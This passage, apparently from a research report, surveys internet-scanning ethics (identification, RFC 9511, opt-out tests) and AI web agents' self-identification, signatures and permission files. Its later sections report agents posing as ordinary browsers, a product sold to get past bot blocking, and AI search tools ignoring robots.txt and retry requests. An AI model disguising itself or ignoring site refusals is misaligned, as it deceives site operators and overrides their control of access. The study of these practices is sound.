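There is better evidence that identification helped the people who did notice the scans. Almost 60% of the exclusion requests came through the email address on the scanners' web page. The page had 6,600 visitors and about 30 views for every complaint. Presumably many visitors read the explanation and decided not to object.

Other operators blocked more than they needed to. About two in five of the machines that the team could not reach from its scanning range were also unreachable from an unrelated range at the university, apparently because their operators had blocked much or all of the university's network. The team therefore added a recommendation that researchers publish the exact range they scan from, so that operators can block it without blocking the rest of the network.

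### The 2017 study: how many scanners document themselves

In *Profiling Internet Scanners* (2017), Mazel, Fontugne and Fukuda examined how well scanners followed the documentation advice. They knew of no earlier study of scanning ethics in practice. They mainly used 15 years of traffic from a link between Japanese universities and the rest of the internet, recorded for 15 minutes a day since 2001. They added longer recordings of one to three days from 2012 to 2015. An automated system labelled traffic as a scan when one source contacted more than 20 destinations, and the team analysed only the TCP scans.

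The team identified 18 organisations or projects by looking up the names of the scanning addresses. It collected their reverse DNS records and web pages, and checked whether the pages explained the scans, gave a contact address, offered an opt-out and listed the addresses in use. It also wrote to those that fell short, in case they had removed pages since the scans, and accepted their answers although it could not verify them.

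Mazel and colleagues concluded that seven of these 18 scanners (39%) fully followed the ZMap guidelines. The seven included Michigan, Rapid7 and SBA Research, the Austrian institute behind much of the email study. Three of the four universities complied fully, but only four of the 14 companies and other groups did.

The test was fairly strict. The University of California, Berkeley had reverse DNS, a web page, a contact address and an opt-out, and apparently failed only because it did not list its scanning addresses. Twelve of the 18 offered some form of opt-out. Shadowserver, a group that scans for insecure machines, did not. It used the second-most scanning addresses in the sample, after Michigan. The 2014 study had found that Shadowserver explained how to request exclusion, so either its pages had changed or the two teams had read them differently.

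But the 39% applies only to scanners that the team could identify, which made up 0.1% of the scanning addresses and 0.44% of the scans in its data. If the team had also counted anonymous scanners, the share that followed the guidelines would have been close to zero.

The identified scanners also behaved differently from the rest. Of all scanning addresses, 33% returned repeatedly to the same machines, which suggests an interest in particular targets, and only 8% probed different addresses within the same range on each pass. The identified groups almost always followed the second pattern once they adopted ZMap or its rival Masscan. This fits their claim that they conduct broad surveys, although an attacker using the same tools would probably leave a similar trace.

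Mazel and colleagues checked what scanners had published, not whether they stopped when someone asked them to, which Kasama and colleagues tested in 2025.

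## 2023 to 2025: a standard for identifying probes, and tests of opt-out

Research scanners that identified themselves each did so in their own way, so an operator had to guess where to look. In November 2023 the IETF published a common format in RFC 9511, *Attribution of Internet Probes* (Vyncke and colleagues, 2023). The IETF approved it by consensus as advice, not as a formal standard, so scanners are free to ignore it.

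### From a probe to its sender

The format centres on a "probe description URI". A URI is an address in a standard form, such as a web address. This one can lead to a file that describes the scan, or give an email address or phone number.

The file has a fixed name and place on the web server, "/.well-known/probing.txt", so an operator can find it without searching. Its format comes from security.txt, a file in which websites tell people where to report security flaws. Suppose a university scans from the address 192.0.2.17, and the reverse DNS record for that address gives the name scan.example.edu. The university's file might look like this:

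```
Canonical: https://scan.example.edu/.well-known/probing.txt
Contact: mailto:scan-team@example.edu
Expires: 2027-06-30T23:59:59Z
Preferred-Languages: en, de
Description: Weekly count of web servers, one SYN to port 443 per address
```

"Canonical" gives the official location of the file, so a reader can tell the original from a copy. "Contact" gives an address to write to, and because the file is public, Vyncke and colleagues recommend a group address over a personal one. "Expires" gives the date after which nobody should rely on the file, and "Preferred-Languages" lists the languages the team can answer in. Vyncke and colleagues added "Description", a single line about the measurement, specifically for scans.

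An operator who finds a strange packet in a log can look up the reverse DNS name of its source address and open probing.txt at that name. If the address has no reverse DNS record, the operator can try the same path at the IP address itself. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already identified its own scans in a similar way, by putting the address of an explanatory web page in reverse DNS.

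This lookup doesn't work for every scanner. Several machines may share one public address, or the address may change often. Researchers who use RIPE Atlas, a network of measurement devices in other people's homes and offices, send probes from addresses they don't control. In these cases the scanner can put the URI in the probe itself. The URI starts at the first byte of the packet's data and ends with a zero byte, and anyone who captures the packet can read it as plain text.

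Putting the URI in the probe can distort the measurement, because some equipment may discard a SYN that carries data. Adding the address of the example file would also increase a 40-byte SYN to 89 bytes and make a full scan over a gigabit connection take about 50% longer. In IPv6 packets, the URI can also go in optional padding, but earlier IETF guidance recommends that such padding contain only zeros and stay under eight bytes. The URI in Vyncke and colleagues' example takes up 44 bytes, and Linux has discarded packets with padding like that since kernel version 3.5. Researchers who want to reach as many machines as possible therefore have a reason to leave the URI out.

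### What the format does not settle

Vyncke and colleagues did not try to cover how fast a scanner should send probes or what they may contain. The file also has no field for opting out, so an operator who wants the probes to stop still has to write to the contact address and hope that someone acts on the message.

The format also doesn't prove who sent a probe, because anyone can put any URI in one. An attacker could name a university, whose staff would then receive angry emails and phone calls. Vyncke and colleagues advise operators who cannot confirm the information to treat the traffic as if it had no attribution. They also warn that following the format does not make a probe trustworthy.

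Operators can get partial confirmation from the DNS. The Internet Census Group, a scanning project led by the security company BitSight, recommends that operators look up the reverse DNS name of the source address, check that it belongs to the project's domain, and then check that the name resolves to the same address. A scanner can make up its reverse DNS name, but only the domain's owner can make that name resolve to the scanner's address. A match shows that the domain's owner acknowledges the address, but not what the owner is doing with it.

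Some large scanners have not provided even the older forms of identification. IPv6 has too many addresses to try them all, so some scanners offer a free time service and then probe the machines that ask them for the time. *Cleaning the NTP Pool* (2026) describes an operator that did this through the NTP Pool, a shared collection of time servers, and scanned from more than 3,000 addresses. The researchers had to work out whom to contact before they could email the operator to ask about opting out. The operator agreed that many of the addresses had no reverse DNS, and later added names for most of them. Its time servers remained unidentified, and neither they nor the scanning machines hosted a web page, though the operator pointed out that the domain in its new DNS names led to a page with opt-out instructions.

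### The ZMap team's revised advice

In *Ten Years of ZMap*, Durumeric and colleagues replaced the seven practices of 2013 with six:

1. Minimise the impact on the internet. Use existing data if they suffice, scan no more than the research needs, keep to the lowest rate that works and publish the results.
2. Signal intent through reverse DNS, WHOIS records and a website where possible, and make the team easy to reach.
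3. Provide a simple way to opt out, and list the scanning addresses so that operators can block them.
4. Investigate the effects beforehand by running new code on the team's own systems and starting with small experiments.
5. Coordinate with local IT and security staff.
6. Disclose security problems responsibly, and consider notifying the owners of vulnerable systems.

The advice to look for existing data first is new, and it may reduce traffic more than any speed limit because it can make a scan unnecessary. The fourth practice reflects experience with SSH, which administrators use to log in remotely. Some harmless attempts to set up an SSH connection appear in the target's log as failed logins, which give an operator good reason to suspect a break-in. The team also dropped its 2013 advice to spread traffic over several source addresses, which had conflicted with the aim of being easy to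 recognise.

The team warns that the six practices are neither requirements nor "the basis for having conducted research ethically." A researcher who follows all six has taken sensible precautions, but still has to show that the study was worth doing and that its risks were acceptable. The warning gives no support to anyone who wants to waive review for a study because it satisfies the list.

The team's exceptions for studies of attackers make sense, because attackers could otherwise recognise the scanner and hide from it, or simply opt out.

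Censys, the search engine for connected machines, makes such an exception in practice. It began as a research project at Michigan and became a company. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) report in *Censys* that its scanning addresses have identifying DNS and WHOIS records and a web page unless there is a specific reason to omit them, such as helping to take down an attacker's servers. The company decides when such a reason applies, and outsiders can't distinguish the resulting unidentified scans from those of someone with something to hide.

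Unattributed scanning is also available as a product setting. In December 2025 an operator complained on a Google forum that scans by Mandiant, Google's security business, came from addresses without reverse DNS. A Google employee replied with links to an opt-out page and a list of scanning addresses, but added that scans do not come from the listed addresses if a setting called "Unattributable IP" is on (*Cannot opt out from Mandiant attacks*, mandiantscam25, 2025). The setting is part of a service customers use to examine their own exposure to the internet, so they may have good reasons to turn it on. But an operator who relied on the published list would miss those scans.

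### ZMap's packet mark

Until 2024, ZMap also marked its probes by default, writing 54321 into the identification field of each one. Every IPv4 packet has this 16-bit field, which normally helps the receiver reassemble a packet that has been split up on the way.

The mark identified the program but not the person running it. Versions of the Mirai and Medusa botnets adopted ZMap between 2021 and 2023, so the mark could appear in an attacker's probe as well as a university's. Anyone could also remove it by changing the code. Researchers still used it to measure how much scan traffic came from ZMap. A network operator could have used it to drop every unmodified ZMap probe without contacting anyone, which was close to a general opt-out for that one program.

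In April 2024, Durumeric and colleagues tested whether the mark affected their results. In three scans of port 80 on 10% of IPv4 addresses, they compared probes with the fixed number to probes with a random number in each packet. The difference in the share of machines that answered was not statistically significant, so few networks with web servers seem to have filtered on the mark.

ZMap switched to random numbers by default in early 2024. The team reports the change alongside the test but gives no reason for it. Operators can no longer recognise the newer probes by a fixed number, and researchers who use the old one to count ZMap traffic will miss them.

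Vyncke and colleagues had advised against using a fixed marker of this sort to signal a probe description URI, because networks along the route might treat marked packets differently. ZMap's test found no sign of different treatment for its own mark, but operators would have more reason to filter packets if they knew the marker meant "research scan".

### Testing whether scanners stop

Kasama and his colleagues at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) tested whether opting out of scans works. *Can't Stop The Scan* (Kasama, Endo and colleagues, 2023), a first version of the work, describes the method.

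In *Darknet Grows Darker*, Kasama, Mori and colleagues began with NICT's darknet, a network telescope like the one in the 2014 Michigan study. They explain that nobody has an ordinary reason to contact an unused address, so the traffic that arrives there is mainly scans, attacks and their side effects. The team worked out which organisations were scanning and how well each one followed the published practices, then sent them real opt-out requests and checked the results. A darknet suits this test because a laboratory that asks a scanner to skip its unused addresses can see whether the probes stop.

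In the 2025 version, Kasama and colleagues report identifying 46 scanning organisations, including some that no earlier study had mentioned. Nearly 70% of the scanners that appeared to be conducting surveys did not reveal their identity. About half of the scanners the team could identify had no effective opt-out. Only seven scanners confirmed that a request came from a legitimate administrator.

The 70% is a share of all apparent survey scanners, while the 50% is a share of only the identifiable ones, so the two can't be added. Together, they suggest that about 15% of apparent survey scanners had both a known identity and an effective opt-out. That estimate holds only if the team counted the same thing both times, which seems unlikely. Opt-out requests go to organisations, but unidentified scanners can be counted only by their addresses, and one organisation may use hundreds of them.

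The word "apparent" also matters, because a scanner's behaviour doesn't show who runs it. In its annual report on the darknet for 2025, NICT treats an unidentified address as a survey scanner if it contacts at least 30 ports and sends at least 300,000 packets to the darknet in a day. A small research project would not meet this rule, but a careful attacker who maps the internet before choosing targets could. If Kasama and colleagues used a similar rule, some of their unidentified scanners were probably not run by researchers.

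In NICT's later figures, too, the share of unidentified scanners depends heavily on whether one counts addresses or packets. In 2025 the institute identified 87 scanning organisations with 17,348 addresses, which sent 34.4% of all packets that reached the darknet. Another 2,490 addresses met the rule for unidentified survey scanners and sent 20.6%. Unidentified scanners therefore made up 13% of the survey addresses but 37% of the survey packets. Both shares are far below 70%, but they exclude unidentified scanners below the threshold, and NICT uses several outside sources to identify addresses.

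NICT still could not find a detailed account of the scans from many of the organisations it had identified, although eight more organisations published their purpose, methods, scanning frequency and opt-out procedure during 2025. NICT listed the purpose of two of the ten busiest scanners, Stretchoid and the Academy for Internet Research, as unclear. It does this when it cannot confirm that an organisation does what its website claims.

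An average address in the same darknet received about 2.5 million packets in 2025, nearly five a minute, compared with about 530,000 in 2016. Scans that NICT classed as surveys, from all scanners combined, made up 55% of the 2025 total.

### Who may opt out, and for how long

A scanner that accepts every opt-out request without a check lets anyone remove a stranger's network. One that demands proof may turn away people with a genuine objection. The current rules of several scanners, taken from Censys' *Opt Out of Data Collection*, the scanning page of Microsoft, the website of the Internet Census Group, Georgia Tech's *Opt-Out Page* and Virginia Tech's *Research Network Scanner*, differ widely:

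| Scanner | Proof of ownership | Length of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | Email from the WHOIS contact, or documents from the domain registrar and internet provider | One year |
| Microsoft | Details that help the company verify ownership | Until the owner asks to reverse it |
| Internet Census Group | None mentioned | Six months, renewable |
| Georgia Tech | None mentioned | Not stated |
| Virginia Tech | None mentioned | Not stated |

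The two universities ask for the least. Georgia Tech asks for an email listing the addresses to exclude and promises to respond immediately, and Virginia Tech promises to exclude a network within 24 hours.

Censys' stricter check protects its data from impostors, but it also limits who can opt out. The WHOIS record for a home connection usually names the internet provider, so the person whose router receives the probes cannot easily prove that the address is theirs. Someone who rents a cloud server cannot opt out at all, because Censys does not exclude addresses used for cloud hosting, which change hands too often. Many of the individuals who had opted out of Michigan's scans by 2014 would probably have trouble opting out under Censys' rules.

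Censys suggests that people in this position block its scanners themselves. It publishes 16 blocks of 256 IPv4 addresses and several IPv6 ranges, and names itself in the user-agent string of its web requests. Blocking stops Censys from collecting new data but does not delete the records it already has.

The ZMap team lets exclusions lapse after one to two years because addresses change hands. A permanent exclusion like Microsoft's will become less accurate, while a six-month exclusion requires the operator to ask twice a year. None of the scanning organizations promises on its page to send a reminder before an exclusion expires.

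Scanners could spare operators much of this work by sharing their exclusion lists. Durumeric and colleagues doubted that this made sense when addresses keep being reassigned. Every copy of a shared list would need to track when each exclusion expires. Institutions would also have to trust each other to verify who had requested exclusion. Someone who objects to a company's daily scans may not mind an annual university survey.

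Without sharing, an operator who wanted to stop probes from all 87 organisations that NICT identified in 2025 would have to write to each one, prove ownership to some and renew the requests on different dates. If Kasama and colleagues' finding still holds, about half of the requests would have no effect.

Durumeric, Clark and colleagues report that Censys has excluded addresses for only 39 organisations, covering 0.03% of the address space. The Michigan team had excluded 0.15% by 2014, although it scanned far less. The four organisations that asked Censys to exclude a block of 65,536 addresses or more are all universities: Caltech, Carnegie Mellon, Indiana and KU Leuven.

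Operators may have become used to scanning since 2014. But more of them may also block scanners themselves, and Censys' rules on proof, expiry and cloud addresses all lower the opt-out figure. Lighter traffic is very unlikely to explain the lower figure. Censys says it sends about 26.5 million probes a second, or one to each public address every two and a half minutes. NICT's count of Censys packets roughly confirms this, at about one every three minutes for each address in its darknet.

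Some operators consider scanning wrong even when they are offered a way to opt out. In a complaint on Censys' forum, *Postfix SMTP server attack from your IPs* (2026), the owner of a server wrote, "I did not opt in to your scanning program." The owner argued that European data protection law puts the burden of compliance on Censys. Censys says that its scans may collect some publicly visible personal data by accident, and that it may process these data on the basis of its legitimate interests and the public interest in security. An opt-out page cannot settle the legal question of whether a connection attempt to a server counts as processing personal data.

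### Who counts as a research scanner

Operators can consult public lists to check whether a scan is research. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects volunteers' reports of attacks, publishes one. *Researchers Scanning the Internet* (Ullrich, 2025) reports that the list covered 36 groups and about 33,000 addresses in May 2025. Ullrich explains that the centre takes people's word that a scan is benign unless it can show malicious intent. The list includes companies that scan for clients.

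This approach is reasonable for a list that mainly helps people interpret their logs, but it becomes a problem when others treat the list as proof. In its report for 2024, NICT says it uses the list, along with other sources such as DNS and WHOIS records, to work out which organisation is behind a scan. A scanner's description of itself can therefore end up in the research institute's statistics on identified survey scanners, although NICT also looks for published addresses or DNS names before it counts an organisation.

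Ullrich recommends RFC 9511 and regards identification as a minimum, because even a simple scan can do damage and the victim needs to know whom to contact. His favourite example is an old bug that crashed Cisco routers when they received an empty packet of a certain type. Censys had a similar accident when a probe that followed its protocol exactly triggered a bug in some Juniper routers. Censys stopped the scan, tested a patch with Juniper, waited while Juniper updated the devices and then slowly resumed.

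### What researchers said about the limits

Crashes smaller than this one may never come to the scanner's attention, according to researchers interviewed for *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (Amin, Athar and colleagues, 2025). The interviews covered 16 of the 26 researchers in one measurement group in the European Union, from master's students to experienced scientists. One participant described administrators who reboot their mail server each time it stops responding. They never write to the scanner because they do not know that a scan caused the problem and may lack the skills to find out. Even a carefully maintained web page and contact address do not help these administrators.

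The operators who complain are the ones who can read a packet log and trace an address. Their systems probably also cope best with a scan, so complaint counts can miss the worst damage.

The participants reported many accidents. One ended an experiment after scanning a million addresses that all led to the same misconfigured router, which became so overloaded that nobody could connect through it. Another recalled a doctoral student whose first scan briefly cut the whole institute off from the internet. Most of those who send probes now test their tools in a laboratory first and limit their speed, but they had no agreed safe rate. One chose a rate below the ZMap team's, while another found a rate by trial and error and still received requests to slow down.

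Honouring opt-out requests also takes more work than the published lists suggest. Participants watched their complaint addresses at weekends and over Christmas, and one advised against starting a scan on a weekend, when nobody may be there to answer if something breaks. One talked at length with an angry administrator who had never heard of the Menlo Report or academic scanning. A small group with nobody to do this work might publish the same opt-out page but provide a much worse service.

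The researchers mostly relied on supervisors, colleagues and the ethics sections of other people's papers to decide where the ethical limits lie. One described the scanning guidelines as recommendations that nobody can enforce. Another called many ethics sections a "fig leaf", written after any harm has already happened. A third had felt "rather safe" while scanning because they had followed all the recommendations. That is understandable, but the ZMap team had warned against using the practices in a similar way.

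Few participants thought ethics boards solved the problem. Participants described boards as slow and lacking technical knowledge, and one said the members were mostly doctors who wanted to know whether anyone would die. Amin and colleagues spoke only to researchers in a single group, not to any board members, so these complaints may not be fair to boards in general.

Some boards had found scans outside their remit, but one participant's board approved a scanning project in stages, first for four months, then for two further periods of six months, and only then for continuous scanning. Boards can therefore review scans in advance, and they can decide in stages as they learn how a scan behaves.

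Some of the researchers wanted more outside judgement. One called for review by technical experts from several institutions. Another preferred that someone else weigh the risks and benefits of a study, because a researcher interested in a topic will probably be biased towards going ahead.

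## 2025 and 2026: how AI agents identify themselves and receive refusals

A web request has much more room for identification than a scanner's probe because it begins with header fields, lines of text that the website's software reads before it answers. By 2026, developers had three main ways to identify their AI agents: a name in the header, a published list of addresses and a digital signature. Each is harder to fake than the one before, but all three are voluntary.

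### From a name to a signature

The user-agent string is the line in a web request where a program identifies itself. Anyone can send any string, so a request labeled "ChatGPT-User" shows only that the sender chose that name. Honest developers can also have a reason to send a misleading string. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that many agents control an ordinary browser such as Chromium, and a developer may want the agent to appear as that browser so that pages display properly.

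A developer can also publish the address ranges that an agent uses, as Censys does for its scanners. This is harder to fake, because the sender has to control an address to receive the reply. However, many agents run on rented cloud machines. The cloud company and the agent's developer both list the same addresses, and neither list is much help in identifying who is renting a machine on a given day. Dedicated addresses are expensive and may have a bad reputation from earlier use. If an agent runs in a user's browser at home, the developer has no fixed range to publish.

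Meunier, of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, describe a stronger method called Web Bot Auth. It uses a pair of keys. The agent's software signs requests with a private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. Suppose a university runs a study from the domain agent-study.example.edu. The method would work as follows:

1. The team publishes its public key in a key directory, a file at a fixed place on its website ("/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory").
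2. Before each request, the agent's software signs selected parts of it with the private key. These must include the name of the site it is visiting or the full address of the page, the address of the key directory, a creation time, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key.
3. The software sends the request with three extra header fields, which contain the signature, a list of what it covers and the address of the directory.
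4. The site fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy, finds the key with the right fingerprint and checks the signature. The check fails if any of the signed parts has changed.

With the long codes replaced by words, the request might look like this:

```
GET /opening-hours HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: study="https://agent-study.example.edu"
Signature-Input: study=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
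    "signature-agent";key="study");created=1796428800;
    expires=1796429100;keyid="FINGERPRINT";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: study=:SIGNATURE:
```

This signature is valid for five minutes and only for this page. The minimum signature covers only the site's name and the directory, so anyone who obtains a copy can reuse it for any page or action on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. A signature also doesn't cover the body of a request, such as the text of a forum post, unless the developer adds a digest of it. A research team that wants to prove what its agent posted would need to include that digest.

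If someone steals the private key, the team can remove the public key from the directory, but sites will accept the stolen key until they refresh their copies.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the request's signer holds the private key matching a public key at a certain web address. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the site has authorised the request. The protocol also does not stop a developer from abandoning one address and starting again at another. It is meant for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

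How much an operator learns therefore depends on the domain. If the directory is on a well-known university's website, the operator can reasonably assume that someone at the university is responsible, and can complain to the university. If it is on a domain registered last week, the operator can recognise the same party next time but may have no idea who it is.

The signature check is similar to the two-way DNS check that some scanning projects recommend, but it applies to the request instead of the IP address. The signature still works when the agent moves to another machine or shares an address with strangers. It also lets a site refuse one study without refusing everything else from the same university. Many operators who blocked Michigan's scans in 2014 had also blocked unrelated parts of the university. Selective blocking requires a team to give each agent it wants to keep separate its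 own key and directory, as Meunier and Major advise.

The signature does not include the agent's purpose, but a companion proposal would add it. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) describes a file in which a developer can give a contact address, the purpose of the visits, the expected request rate and the robots.txt instructions that the agent follows. The file resembles the probing.txt file for scanners in RFC 9511, with added fields for request rate and robots.txt compliance. Most fields are optional, and the format for request rates is still undecided. A site cannot confirm from the file that the stated purpose is true.

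### Where the standard stands

The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page describes the working group developing the standard. The IETF approved the group's charter on October 23, 2025. The IETF (2025) recorded several objections in its minutes of a meeting in Montréal less than two weeks later. Some participants wanted the group to define the problem and use cases first. One thought that an existing method, in which both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates, would require fewer resources.

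Another participant, Jonathan Hoyland, warned that anyone can host someone else's public key on their own website. The current draft largely deals with this by making the signature cover the address of the key directory. An impostor who copies a public key therefore cannot claim the owner's signed requests as their own, and cannot sign new ones without the private key.

The charter called for the group to submit its technical specifications for approval in April 2026 and its operational advice in August. In early September, the IETF page still listed both milestones with no documents attached. On September 1, the text by Meunier and Major became an official working group draft. It is intended for the standards track but is not yet a standard and may still change. This version expires on March 5, 2027.

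Even a finished standard would leave out much of what an operator might want to know about an unfamiliar agent. The charter excludes a vocabulary for bots' intentions, tracking of their reputation, and methods for detecting bots that don't take part. It also covers only HTTP, the protocol of the web, so if a research agent sends someone an email, the recipient can't use Web Bot Auth to identify it.

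### How a site can state its wishes

The oldest way for a site to refuse automated visitors is robots.txt, which dates from 1994. It can set different rules for different programs, but it can't allow a program to read a page while forbidding it to submit the form on that page.

Developers also disagree about whether robots.txt applies to agents. OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" when a person's question triggers the visit. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes no such exception. Perplexity, an AI search company, argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant. That argument is weaker for a research agent, which often visits a page only because a researcher wants to see what the agent does.

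Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a file called agent-permissions.json for rules about actions. A site would publish it at a fixed location, and individual pages could link to their own versions. The examples include these rules:

- An agent must not click elements that the site has labelled "no-agent".
- It must ask a human for confirmation before it follows a link.
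- It may click "Post" at most ten times an hour.
- If it creates an account, it must add "_bot" to the end of the username.
- It must not send direct messages to users, although it may write to the site's administrators.

The first three are in a structured form, so ordinary software can block a forbidden click before it happens. The last two are in plain English, so the agent's language model has to interpret them correctly and remember them during the task. The username rule is especially useful because people reading a forum post can see the account name but not the signature on the web request.

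Like robots.txt, the file relies on voluntary compliance. Marro and colleagues expect some agents to break the rules, but hope that sites will concentrate on blocking those and admit the rest. They explain that major search engines have followed robots.txt because their interests roughly match those of publishers, while scrapers built to collect as much data as possible often ignore it. They expect the new file to appeal mainly to sites such as shops and booking services, which benefit when agents use them. A research agent that compares products but never buys anything offers such a site less, so the site's owner may have little reason to write rules that account for experiments.

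These files also apply only to sites, not to the individuals an agent contacts. The site owner sets even the rule against direct messages, and may allow messages that some users do not want. Internet providers similarly decided for their customers when they opted whole networks out of scans. Someone who receives an email has no such file in which to refuse in advance. An agent could find a shopkeeper's address on a website, follow every rule on that site and still send the shopkeeper an unwanted message. The shopkeeper can ask the sender to stop only after the first message, and the request works only if someone on the research team adds the address to an exclusion list that every copy of the agent uses.

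### What developers disclose

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025. They found the following:

| Documented practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Stable user-agent strings and address ranges published | 7 |
| Browser-like user-agent strings and home or local addresses | 6 |
| Cryptographic signatures on requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |
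| Statement that the developer's crawlers respect robots.txt | 6 |
| No documented default disclosure that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| No clear statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or methods of web access | 16 |

CAPTCHAs are puzzles that sites use to keep automated visitors out. The six agents in the second row are hard to tell from people with the checks an operator would normally try first. The company Browser Use advertised that its agent could browse "like a human" and get past systems that block bots. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

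Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so the figures describe documentation rather than behaviour. An agent with no documented disclosure might still identify itself. The team gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Thirteen of the products were business platforms, whose developers generally leave it to the customer to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

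Researchers who build their agent on a commercial product cannot assume that it will identify itself or follow a site's rules. They would have to check its requests on their own server and add whatever is missing, if the product allows it.

### What search agents did on test sites

*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence about a simpler kind of agent, which fetches pages to answer a user's question. The researchers set up two websites and, between September 15 and November 10, 2026, asked AI services questions about pages on them. They put a different tag for each service in the web addresses, so they could tell which service had caused a page request even if the request came under a false name.

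The main tests covered the search tools that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which makes the Grok models, sell to software developers:

| Behaviour | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | An ordinary Mac browser |
| Median requests per question | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Fetched robots.txt | No | Yes | None that the team could attribute |
| Requests after "forbidden" or "not found" | 1 | 1 | 4 to 14 |
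| Response to "unavailable, retry after ten seconds" | Retried too soon | Did not retry | Sent its usual overlapping requests |

xAI's requests came from more than a thousand networks. In a random sample of 100, only 38 came from hosting companies, so most apparently did not come from data centres. An operator who wanted to refuse them could not easily do so by name or by address.

Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt. The test establishes this for OpenAI, because its program never read the file and so could not follow it. The evidence for xAI is a little weaker because the team could not put its tag in the address of robots.txt, and so could not have attributed a request for that file from something that looked like a browser. Almost all of Anthropic's page requests (99.9%) came within an hour of a request for robots.txt. This shows that Anthropic's tool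 reads the file, but the tests could not show whether it obeys a ban, because the file on the test sites allowed all access.

The team also correctly reports that no service acted on the instruction to wait. This makes Anthropic's tool sound worse than it was, because the tool gave up after one failure, which puts less load on a site than waiting ten seconds and trying again. OpenAI and Anthropic also complied with a direct refusal, stopping after a single "forbidden" response, though only one had read the advance notice.

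Some of the services kept copies of pages and used them to answer other customers' questions. After the team changed a page, OpenAI's answers started reflecting the new version after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic and xAI gave outdated answers for a day or more. As with Censys, blocking further visits therefore may not stop a service from using what it has already collected.

A tool's behaviour could also change during the study. A site can mark a page "no-store" to ask visitors not to keep a copy. On the team's own sites, Anthropic's tool ignored this mark until October 15 and respected it in every test from October 17 onward. If researchers rely on a company's tool, its behaviour may become better or worse during an experiment than they promised at the start.

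These tools only read pages, so the study did not test how an agent treats rules about clicking, posting or messaging.

### Tying an agent to someone accountable

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan, Kevin Wei and colleagues argued that society needs shared systems outside AI agents to govern their dealings with others. Training agents to behave well is not enough, in their view, because agents deal with people, companies and other agents that their developers do not control. One function of these systems would be to link an agent's actions to a person or another legal entity, which would give others more reason to trust the agent and discourage its user from misusing it. The team compared these systems to HTTPS, which much online activity depends on.

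*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, notes that agents often act through a user's own account, so a site cannot tell the agent's actions from the user's. It recommends that agents instead prove which powers the user has delegated to them and remain identifiable as separate from the user. In an experiment, this would also help researchers show whether the agent or a member of the team sent a particular message.

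Other proposals differ on how much a site should learn about who sends a request. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents declare their identity, the human they represent and their intent in every request. In return, sites would limit the agents' request rate instead of blocking them. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a system that lets sites admit wanted bots and limit their traffic without linking a request to a particular sender.

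Anonymous access might solve the problem of load, but an operator whose site breaks would have nobody to write to, so a research agent that used only this method would not meet the identification condition. A key tied to a named individual, however, can be used to track that person across sites. Meunier and Major suggest that a key represent a role or an organisation instead. That would suit an experiment, where the research team and its institution are usually the obvious parties to hold responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign for commercial agents, because a model developer, a platform and a user may each control part of what the agent does.

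*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee its actions, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. A team can describe a SYN scan exactly before it starts, because the program sends the same kind of packet every time. It can also describe an agent's goal and tools in advance, but usually not every action the agent will take.

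A team can also run many instances of one agent at once, and if they share a key, an outsider cannot tell them apart. The outsider could use the signature to send a complaint to the right team, but the team would need its own logs to find out which instance was responsible and why it acted as it did. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as having independent identities.

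### Recognising agents from their traffic

All these methods depend on the agent's operator choosing to take part. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, tested whether a site can recognise an agent without relying on what its operator declares. They noted that a signature does not show whether a language model is involved, since a simple script can use the same key. They wanted to help sites that welcome agents keep out scripts, which can submit junk much more cheaply than agents can.

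Their first method was a reversed CAPTCHA, meant to be easy for language models and hard for simple programs. The site fills a template with names and values to produce a long passage, then asks a question about it. Eight models and two scripts tried 100 of these challenges, and overall accuracy was 96.5%. A challenge used an average of 1,647 tokens, the units of text that companies bill for when someone uses their models. An agent trying to pass as a person would have no reason to take the test.

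The second method is more relevant to disclosure because it works without the visitor's cooperation. Xu and Li recorded 720 visits to a shopping site by twelve people, six types of bot and three types of agent. They extracted 40 features of the web traffic and of how each visitor used the pages, and trained four classifiers to distinguish the three groups. The classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on tasks that were not in their training data.

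This result is promising, but a test of twelve people cannot represent the many ways people use websites, including with screen readers or other assistive software. Developers could also change their agents' behaviour to avoid detection.

Even at the same accuracy, many of the visitors a site identified as agents could be people or ordinary bots. Suppose 100 of a site's 10,000 visits come from agents, and the classifier is wrong about 4.2% of visits in every group. It would recognise about 96 of the agents, but might also mistake as many as 416 other visitors for agents. A site that blocked every visitor identified as an agent could turn away more people than agents.

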